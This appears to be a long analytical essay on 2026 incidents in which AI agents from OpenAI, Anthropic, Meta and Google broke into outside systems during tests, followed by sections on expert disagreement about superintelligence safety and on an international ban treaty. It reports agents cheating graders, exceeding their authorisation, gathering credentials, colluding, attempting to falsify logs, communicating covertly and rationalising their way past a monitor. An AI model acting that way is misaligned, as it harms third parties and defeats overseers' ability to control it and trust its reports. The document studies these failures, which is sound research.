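Many security specialists did not see the July attack as a rebellion by the AI. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said, "It's not gone rogue." He said the agent had cheated to do what people asked of it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the attack more of a containment story than an attacker story. LeCun made a similar point when he complained about leaky sandboxes.

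They have good evidence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents stuck on problems they could not solve by permitted means, in a test that gave them little reason to stop.

OpenAI had also run the test without its best protections. It later found that the instructions and software around its commercial products could make the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside infrastructure. The monitors it had at the time were not running on the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

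But a leaky sandbox explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why 700 of them attacked it. Some understood that they were going too far. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, but continued in order to get a solution. Another paused over the harm it might do, until a fellow agent posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused treated this as authorisation, although its peer had no authority to give it.

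Most of the agents had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check.

The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and that there was little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers. These accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though the two organisations may have examined different records. Trying to deceive a grader is less alarming than trying to deceive a person, but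 it takes much the same skill.

The strongest evidence for the misalignment reading is that the agents worked together in ways nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to its peers.

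OpenAI had partly taught the model to behave this way by accident. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and OpenAI found that this probing became more common as one training run went on. Sharing information with other agents without permission also increased. This is evidence against the idea that the agents spontaneously developed a will of their own, but they were still misaligned, because training had pushed the model away from what its developers intended.

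Some agents, however, read the message board, called the attack unethical and left, and one took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

The outside inquiry has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. The main findings are still fairly secure, because OpenAI's own account agrees with most of them, even though the company had good reason to present itself more favorably.

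### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. In August it found a fourth case, from the previous January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

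On 6 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Meta, gave the model internet access by mistake (The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Irregular had also run the environment in Anthropic's first three cases. According to Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular linked Meta's breach to what was apparently the same evaluation as in Anthropic's cases. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

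Google had known of three similar cases since July but did not disclose them until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. According to Willison (2026), Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time. The public record of incidents therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose, which is a good argument for the compulsory reporting that the scientists' letter proposed.

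| Model | What it did to real systems | What it did when they looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | Unclear; it had earlier tried and failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Argued itself back into believing in a simulation and continued |
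| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Continued at first, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Meta's model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Breached a company and altered its internal environment | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini | Entered protected systems in three cases | Stopped |

These cases differed from OpenAI's. A mistake had left the Claude models' test environment connected to the internet, so they did not break out of anything. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access and that their job was to attack a target. Each worked alone, over seven runs lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Meta's model also got online through a tester's mistake. All of this favours the security reading, and at first Anthropic agreed, calling its three incidents "closer to a harness and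 operational failure than a model alignment failure".

Anthropic has since changed its mind. In a later assessment, it blamed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and the other was recklessness.

Its best evidence comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was partly a rationalisation.

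The other cases are less worrying. Opus 4.7 became much less willing to attack when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, so a better description of the task might have prevented most of the damage. The internal research model stopped by itself, which Anthropic first took as encouraging, but it kept attacking in most re-runs, so stopping the first time may have been luck. Google's model stopped in all three cases, which fits the security reading best. Based on what Meta has disclosed, a simple testing error explains how its model got online, but the company has said too little about the model's reasoning to judge the rest.

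People sometimes add an earlier incident, from April, to this list. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox and contacted a researcher after testers had told it to try to escape. The incident is evidence of what the model could do, but little evidence of whether it would exceed its instructions.

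### What came to light after Hinton's statement

Two more OpenAI incidents became known only after Hinton's 7 September statement, so they cannot have influenced it or the drafting of Sobel's bill.

On 20 September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The halt lasted until 1 October and was separate from the two-week pause the company had announced in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

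The incident came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan for stronger controls. This suggests that containing such models is difficult even for a company that is trying hard, though limited internet access alone is consistent with either reading. But OpenAI's response had improved. In June its responders let a suspicious test continue, while in September the company stopped its most important work for 11 days.

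On 25 September, during that halt, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online in 53 cases. This was the first known security incident at the company to affect user data, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). The images came from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data, and had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said the links to the images were not publicly accessible, most of the images were already offline, and it was working with the platforms to remove the rest.

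OpenAI also disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The same day, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the company's agents had created nearly a million links containing encoded information.

The leaked images look like carelessness with data, both by the agents and by the company that gave them access to it. Nothing suggests that the agents exposed anyone deliberately. The links may have been a way for agents to pass messages to one another, since OpenAI had described agents in training doing something similar in August. If so, unauthorised communication was far more widespread than the July attack alone implied.

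### From these agents to a superintelligence

None of these incidents was a loss of control in the full sense, because people could still stop the systems, though only once they knew there was something to stop. When OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down the agents and locked away the model. Even in July, this was not quite as simple as switching off one program, because on 19 July agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

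The 2026 incidents show most directly that four of the leading companies did not always contain the systems they already had. Where an intrusion is known to have ended early, the model, not the developer, ended it. A company that cannot contain today's models has given no reason to think it could contain a far more capable one with the same methods.

That inference is weaker than it looks because OpenAI had better methods it was not using. The July attack is better evidence that companies are careless than that containment is impossible. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers warned better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Anthropic's test of a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident supports their warning, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and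 nothing harmful was happening. If a model can mislead its monitor without apparently trying to, a superintelligence that did try would be much harder to catch.

The evidence about motives is more indirect. On a small scale, the July agents did something like what Hinton predicts in his argument about subgoals, gathering access and credentials for whatever use the group might find. Their behavior also bears on a weak point in his argument, the claim that a system could know what people meant and still go against it. Several agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it.

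The agents took over servers to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had a goal of gaining power over people. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. A superintelligence with an ambitious, open-ended goal might go much further, but we can't infer that it would from the agents of 2026, because nobody knows how it would be trained or what goals it would have.

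There is also no clear trend to project forward. At OpenAI, agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, while Anthropic's newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. But the later models took such action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

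An agent that sought control to stop people from correcting it, rather than to get a better score, would be more direct evidence for Hinton's fear.

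## Whether scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely

In his warning of 7 September, Hinton said that scientists have not agreed on whether people can control superintelligence and develop it safely. That is true, and anyone can check it. Evidence that experts are worried does not show whether a safe method exists, although people often treat it as if it did. Engineers all agree that bridges can collapse, for example, and still know how to build one that stays up. Many researchers agree that the risk from superintelligence is real, but they disagree widely about its size, and none of them can show that a method of control would work.

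### Whether the risk is real

The best evidence about researchers in general is an October 2023 survey, which is getting old. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, emailed people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). In one version of a question about catastrophe, it asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

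The organisers asked about such outcomes in four ways. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which asked about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Because that is only one way AI could cause extinction, it can't be likelier than extinction from AI of any kind, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the 5% roughly indicates how seriously researchers take the risk and is a poor measure of the risk itself.

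Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already fear an AI apocalypse. A University College London survey seems to support him. Only about 3% of the researchers mentioned anything like an apocalypse when asked an open question about their worries, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

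The two surveys are compatible, just as someone setting off on a long drive would probably name traffic as a worry but would not put the chance of a fatal crash at zero. Dietterich's objection could explain why the median was 5% rather than 2%. It explains less well why so few researchers dismissed the idea, since respondents could enter any number, including zero.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or the bias may run the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. The result can depend heavily on who answers. When researchers put nearly the same question to the audience at a public event at Harvard University, before it began, the mean answer was 50.5%.

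Some campaigners claim more agreement than the survey supports. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), refers to a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Part of its evidence is that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. It is alarming that so many researchers think their field's success could be that dangerous, but 38% is not a consensus, and the other 62% put the chance below 10%.

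The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an official scientific view. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, contributed to its second edition, which appeared in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

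The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to pose a full risk of loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary. It also found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable. These findings came five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts' agreement went no further than treating loss of control as a serious possibility. The first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

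### How large it is

People who work on AI safety often give estimates far above the survey's median. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, said he thought the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years. Klainerman (2026) collected both figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence.

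| Source of estimate | Figure | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | None given | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | A decade | None |
| Irving | About 50% | None given | None |
| Williams | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The survey's 5% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is further from Irving's 50%, which covers fewer outcomes, than it looks. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody slows AI down, so his overall estimate could be closer to the others. If he thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger, that estimate would be 35%.

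Irving said he was not claiming precision. He chose a figure near 50% because several of the most basic disputes about AI remain open, including what a superintelligence would be able to do and what would motivate it. But uncertainty doesn't by itself lead to 50%. Someone equally uncertain could start from the many disasters that experts predicted and that never happened, and arrive at 2%. Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" despite the same open disputes.

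The views of the people closest to the work may deserve more weight because they know the most about frontier models. Hubinger and Williams also had no obvious commercial reason to alarm the public about their employers' product. But safety staff are a selected group too, since people who think the danger absurd seldom take jobs in alignment.

Nobody has a track record of predicting whether superintelligence can be built safely, because the question can be settled only once. But experts' record of predicting the speed of AI progress should make them humble. In a 2025 survey, the most confident quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live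 Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Some well-informed people therefore badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though that doesn't show whether they are also wrong about how dangerous it is.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) bases that figure on the answers that 241 language models from 33 developers gave to the survey's question. Language models learn from what people have written, so their answers mostly reflect the same debate among people.

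The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he is no expert and did not share its founder's level of concern. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and noted that even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction would be worth the effort. On that reasoning, people can agree that the problem needs work without agreeing on the size of the risk. Hinton's condition is harder to meet because it requires scientists to agree that the work has succeeded.

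### Whether anyone has a method that works

The leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping a superintelligence safe, as Irving described them in an interview with 80,000 Hours:

- **Character training** tries to give a model good values or good rules. Anthropic mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and adds a few firm rules. OpenAI has relied on many more rules and has put more weight on deferring to people.
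- **Scalable oversight** uses AI models to help judge the work of other models, or their own, once that work becomes too difficult for people to judge unaided.
- **Monitoring** watches what models do and, where possible, what is happening inside them, so that developers can catch bad behaviour and train it away.

Irving thinks this combination could work, but he complains that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are below human level in many ways, trained on tasks that people can still check. He expects an abrupt change once models pass human ability, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding.

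Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, which it did fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry as well, the good behaviour did not carry over, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Newer models generalise better, but Irving does not think anyone should rely on that improvement continuing up to superintelligence.

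Dario Amodei was more hopeful than Irving when they worked together at OpenAI. According to Irving, Amodei believed that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it bigger, the good behaviour would generalise. They sketched the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Both have since worked at the centre of the field, with access to far better models, and they still seem to disagree. Their dispute is much stronger evidence against a consensus than a survey is, because it is about whether the method works.

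A known flaw in scalable oversight shows why the problem is difficult. One version of scalable oversight is a debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a person who doesn't know the answer picks the winner. Researchers hope the honest debater will have an advantage because it can point out the liar's mistake. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, tested this with human debaters arguing over physics problems. She and her colleagues fixed several loopholes but could not fix one, in which the dishonest debater made a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the liar could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would name it.

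Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving says there is still no good solution. A superintelligence would be better at finding flaws, but also at constructing arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Experiments on today's models cannot show which ability would be stronger, because the models cannot sustain a debate beyond a few exchanges. "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale," Irving said.

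Irving has some interest in calling present methods inadequate, because his new organisation exists to find better ones. But researchers in general seem to agree that the question is open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, lists problems that its contributors think scientists should work on, including how to assess the risk of losing control and how to verify that a system works as specified. Their inclusion suggests that researchers don't yet have a proven way of doing either.

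Scientists have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Ajeya Cotra of METR called the science of loss of control "nascent", and said even that was generous. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or has only taught them to pass the tests.

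### What reviewers and staff have found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed arguments a company has made that its own models are safe. It covers models up to mid-July and rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Its argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

Three METR researchers, including Barnes, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher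 risk.

Anthropic and its reviewers therefore agreed on the verdict, but the reviewers' main reason will not last, just as Hinton's tiger cub will not stay weak. Anthropic partly accepts this point, listing among the report's limitations that a model's capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as it grows.

The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI automates AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

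METR had greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A scientific consensus has to include scientists outside Anthropic and its chosen reviewers, who might interpret the evidence differently but cannot see it.

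In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reported that frontier models are getting harder to oversee and that alignment is not solved.

Employees with access to the evidence Anthropic redacts, or to its equivalent at OpenAI, have not reached a consensus either. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report doesn't show what share of staff agree.

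### How much time there is

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The update's forecasters all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually every task, which is close to the 2025 Statement's definition of superintelligence.

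Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, which could start the feedback loop that Hinton and Amodei fear. But a forecast based on one laboratory could easily be wrong, especially if outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. A laboratory that doubles its research speed once also may not double it again.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median estimate was 2040. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI research depends on experiments and computing power as well as on clever researchers. If so, a million AI researchers would soon have to wait for the same computers, which would slow the feedback loop. But he still gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement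 would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Irving's forecast lies between the two, at roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. Larger groups of forecasters tend to be more cautious, though their timelines have also shortened. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds that AI would match people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in the 2022 survey. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. By December, leading models often finished tasks of that length, though perhaps not 80% of the time.

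Whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2040 matters more for Hinton's condition than whether the risk is 10% or 50%. Scientists might be able to develop a method, test it on successive models and persuade the doubters in fourteen years, but almost certainly not in one. Irving believes that scientists will not resolve their main disagreements until it is too late to change course, and he wants AI development to pause now. If he is right, a rule that requires consensus would forbid superintelligence throughout the period when it first became possible to build.

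### What would count as a consensus

Neither Hinton nor the 2025 Statement defines what would count as a consensus. Scientists in other fields have had to decide when they had reached agreement about a danger, and three of those fields offer partial models.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research, attaches a level of confidence to each finding, and submits a summary that governments approve line by line. The International AI Safety Report is similar, except that governments do not control its wording. If governments had to approve the report, they would find it harder to ignore its findings later, but a government eager to build superintelligence could weaken those findings.

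The IPCC is also slow. Governments founded it in 1988, and it first called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" in 2021. It had more than a century of temperature records. An AI panel would have to judge a system that nobody had built, and deciding whether something is safe is harder than confirming that a change is happening.

Drug approval, the model Hinton likes, is quicker because a company has to convince only one regulator, using trials whose goals it set in advance. Nobody could safely run such a trial on a superintelligence. But in drug approval, unlike in AI reviews, the FDA receives the trial data and makes its own decision, which the company cannot veto. When METR reviewed Anthropic's models, Anthropic set the terms.

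The closest precedent for a ban that ends when scientists are satisfied comes from genetics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to keep some experiments off limits but resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. One safeguard was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, opposed the restrictions, so the agreement was not unanimous. The US government turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the years as experiments continued without harm.

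Asilomar shows that scientists can pause research, agree on conditions and resume within a year. But the biologists had a form of containment they could test on harmless organisms first, and most of them depended on public grants, which a government could withdraw. AI companies have private money and strong commercial reasons to continue. The biologists also gathered evidence by starting with low-risk experiments and moving gradually to riskier ones. AI researchers can do the same with weaker models only if Irving is wrong about an abrupt change at human level or somebody finds a way to predict what happens beyond it.

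A workable version for superintelligence could borrow from all three. Before seeing any results, an international panel would publish what evidence it would accept. Its members would have no stake in the companies and would see everything the companies' own staff see. Developers would have to predict how their methods would perform on each new model and be right repeatedly, because a record of correct predictions is the best reason to trust a theory's next one. The panel would also have to publish enough for outside scientists to check its judgement, as Cotra now asks of evaluators. A large majority of the panel could then declare a consensus, with the dissenters' reasons attached.

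The panel also should not approve a superintelligence just because no member can point to a mistake in the argument that it is safe. By the time anyone could build one, AI systems would probably be writing much of that argument, which could be thousands of pages long. Barnes's debaters lost to liars whose arguments had flaws they could not find.

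## Whether a ban could be enforced

If a panel of scientists refused to approve superintelligence, someone would still have to stop people from building it without approval. Police and courts can do that within a country, and campaigners hope a treaty could do it worldwide.

### What one country can do alone

Little training of frontier AI models seems to take place in Britain. Companies seldom reveal where they train their models, so outsiders cannot calculate Britain's share, but most leading companies are American or Chinese. Even Google DeepMind's researchers in London can run training in Google's data centres abroad.

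Britain's shortage of data centres is not severe enough to act as a ban in itself, although Narayan treated it as one. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100, the chip analysts use as a unit of computing power. At half its top speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about seven months and 10^25 in about three weeks. A laboratory with Anthropic's methods and sole use of the machine could therefore train a fairly advanced model on it.

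Sobel's bill would give the authorities power to stop that. If the ban also covered DeepMind's projects abroad, the company could move the staff who ran them to California, losing only the time the move took. The bill would have little direct effect on whether anyone builds superintelligence.

Supporters of a national ban mostly value it as a first step. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the 2025 Statement, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it worldwide. Britain would give up little, so its example might not persuade countries with more to lose. But a working law would still give other governments a text to copy and give British inspectors some practice.

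An American ban would do far more, because it would bind most of the leading companies, but its effect would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

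### The most detailed treaty proposal

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published that proposal in November 2025. It includes a complete draft treaty and explains each article. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body under them would run the inspections.

The ban would be conditional. Possible conditions for lifting it include an established consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence and a record of solving alignment problems over several years, which is close to Hinton's condition. The treaty also avoids much of the difficulty the British and American bills have with definitions, because it would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the model could do.

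| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which it released in 2024. People could keep using existing models but could not improve them much. MIRI's researchers point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, so navies had to scrap dozens of large warships. Japan left that treaty in 1936.

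Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a registered facility. Owners would keep their chips. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since MIRI's own timetable allows two years to track down the smallest clusters. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

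At registered sites, inspectors would watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

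A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously. The council would begin with only two members, China and the United States, so each could block any inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

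MIRI's researchers propose filling some of this gap with spying and whistleblowers. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would keep watching each other's countries, each government would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that makes it possible to spread training across many small sites, or that improves AI chips. For the most dangerous topics, it would also forbid funding, teaching and publishing. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

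This is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to check, because a few people with a new idea don't need a large building or an unusual amount of electricity. In the United States it could also conflict with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional.

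**Responses to violation.** Members would normally start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to treat these actions as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips.

Such threats might deter a small country. They are much less credible against China or the United States, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. MIRI's researchers mention a less violent deterrent but do not include it in their proposal. Each of the two countries would have kill switches that could permanently shut down the other's registered clusters.

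They also admit that no government yet has the political will to adopt the treaty, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that rulers could abuse the surveillance powers. They also acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could move quickly, because the world would keep its AI chips.

Another weakness has become much more serious since they wrote. The plan focuses on preventing new training because, in August 2025, it was not clear that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model could largely automate AI research, governments would also need to control how people used it, which would require more invasive measures. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. Inspectors would now have to check how people were using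 existing models, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Better training methods would gradually loosen a limit like 10^24. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a result that needs *C* operations today will fit under a limit of *L* after

*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *L*) ÷ ln *g* years.

MIRI's researchers used an estimate that the computation needed to achieve a given AI result falls by a factor of 3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the factor at about 6. A result that needs 10^26 operations now would need only 10^24, the treaty's upper limit, after about 4.2 years at the slower rate or 2.6 years at the faster one. The limit already allows more than it did in August 2025, because 10^24 operations now achieve what would then have taken roughly four to eleven times as many.

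The larger problem is that the computer needed also shrinks, until inspectors can no longer find it. The next table uses MIRI's figures for the speed of an H100 and MIRI's judgement of how hard each size of cluster is to detect.

| Cluster | How easy to find | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Time for the same result after 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
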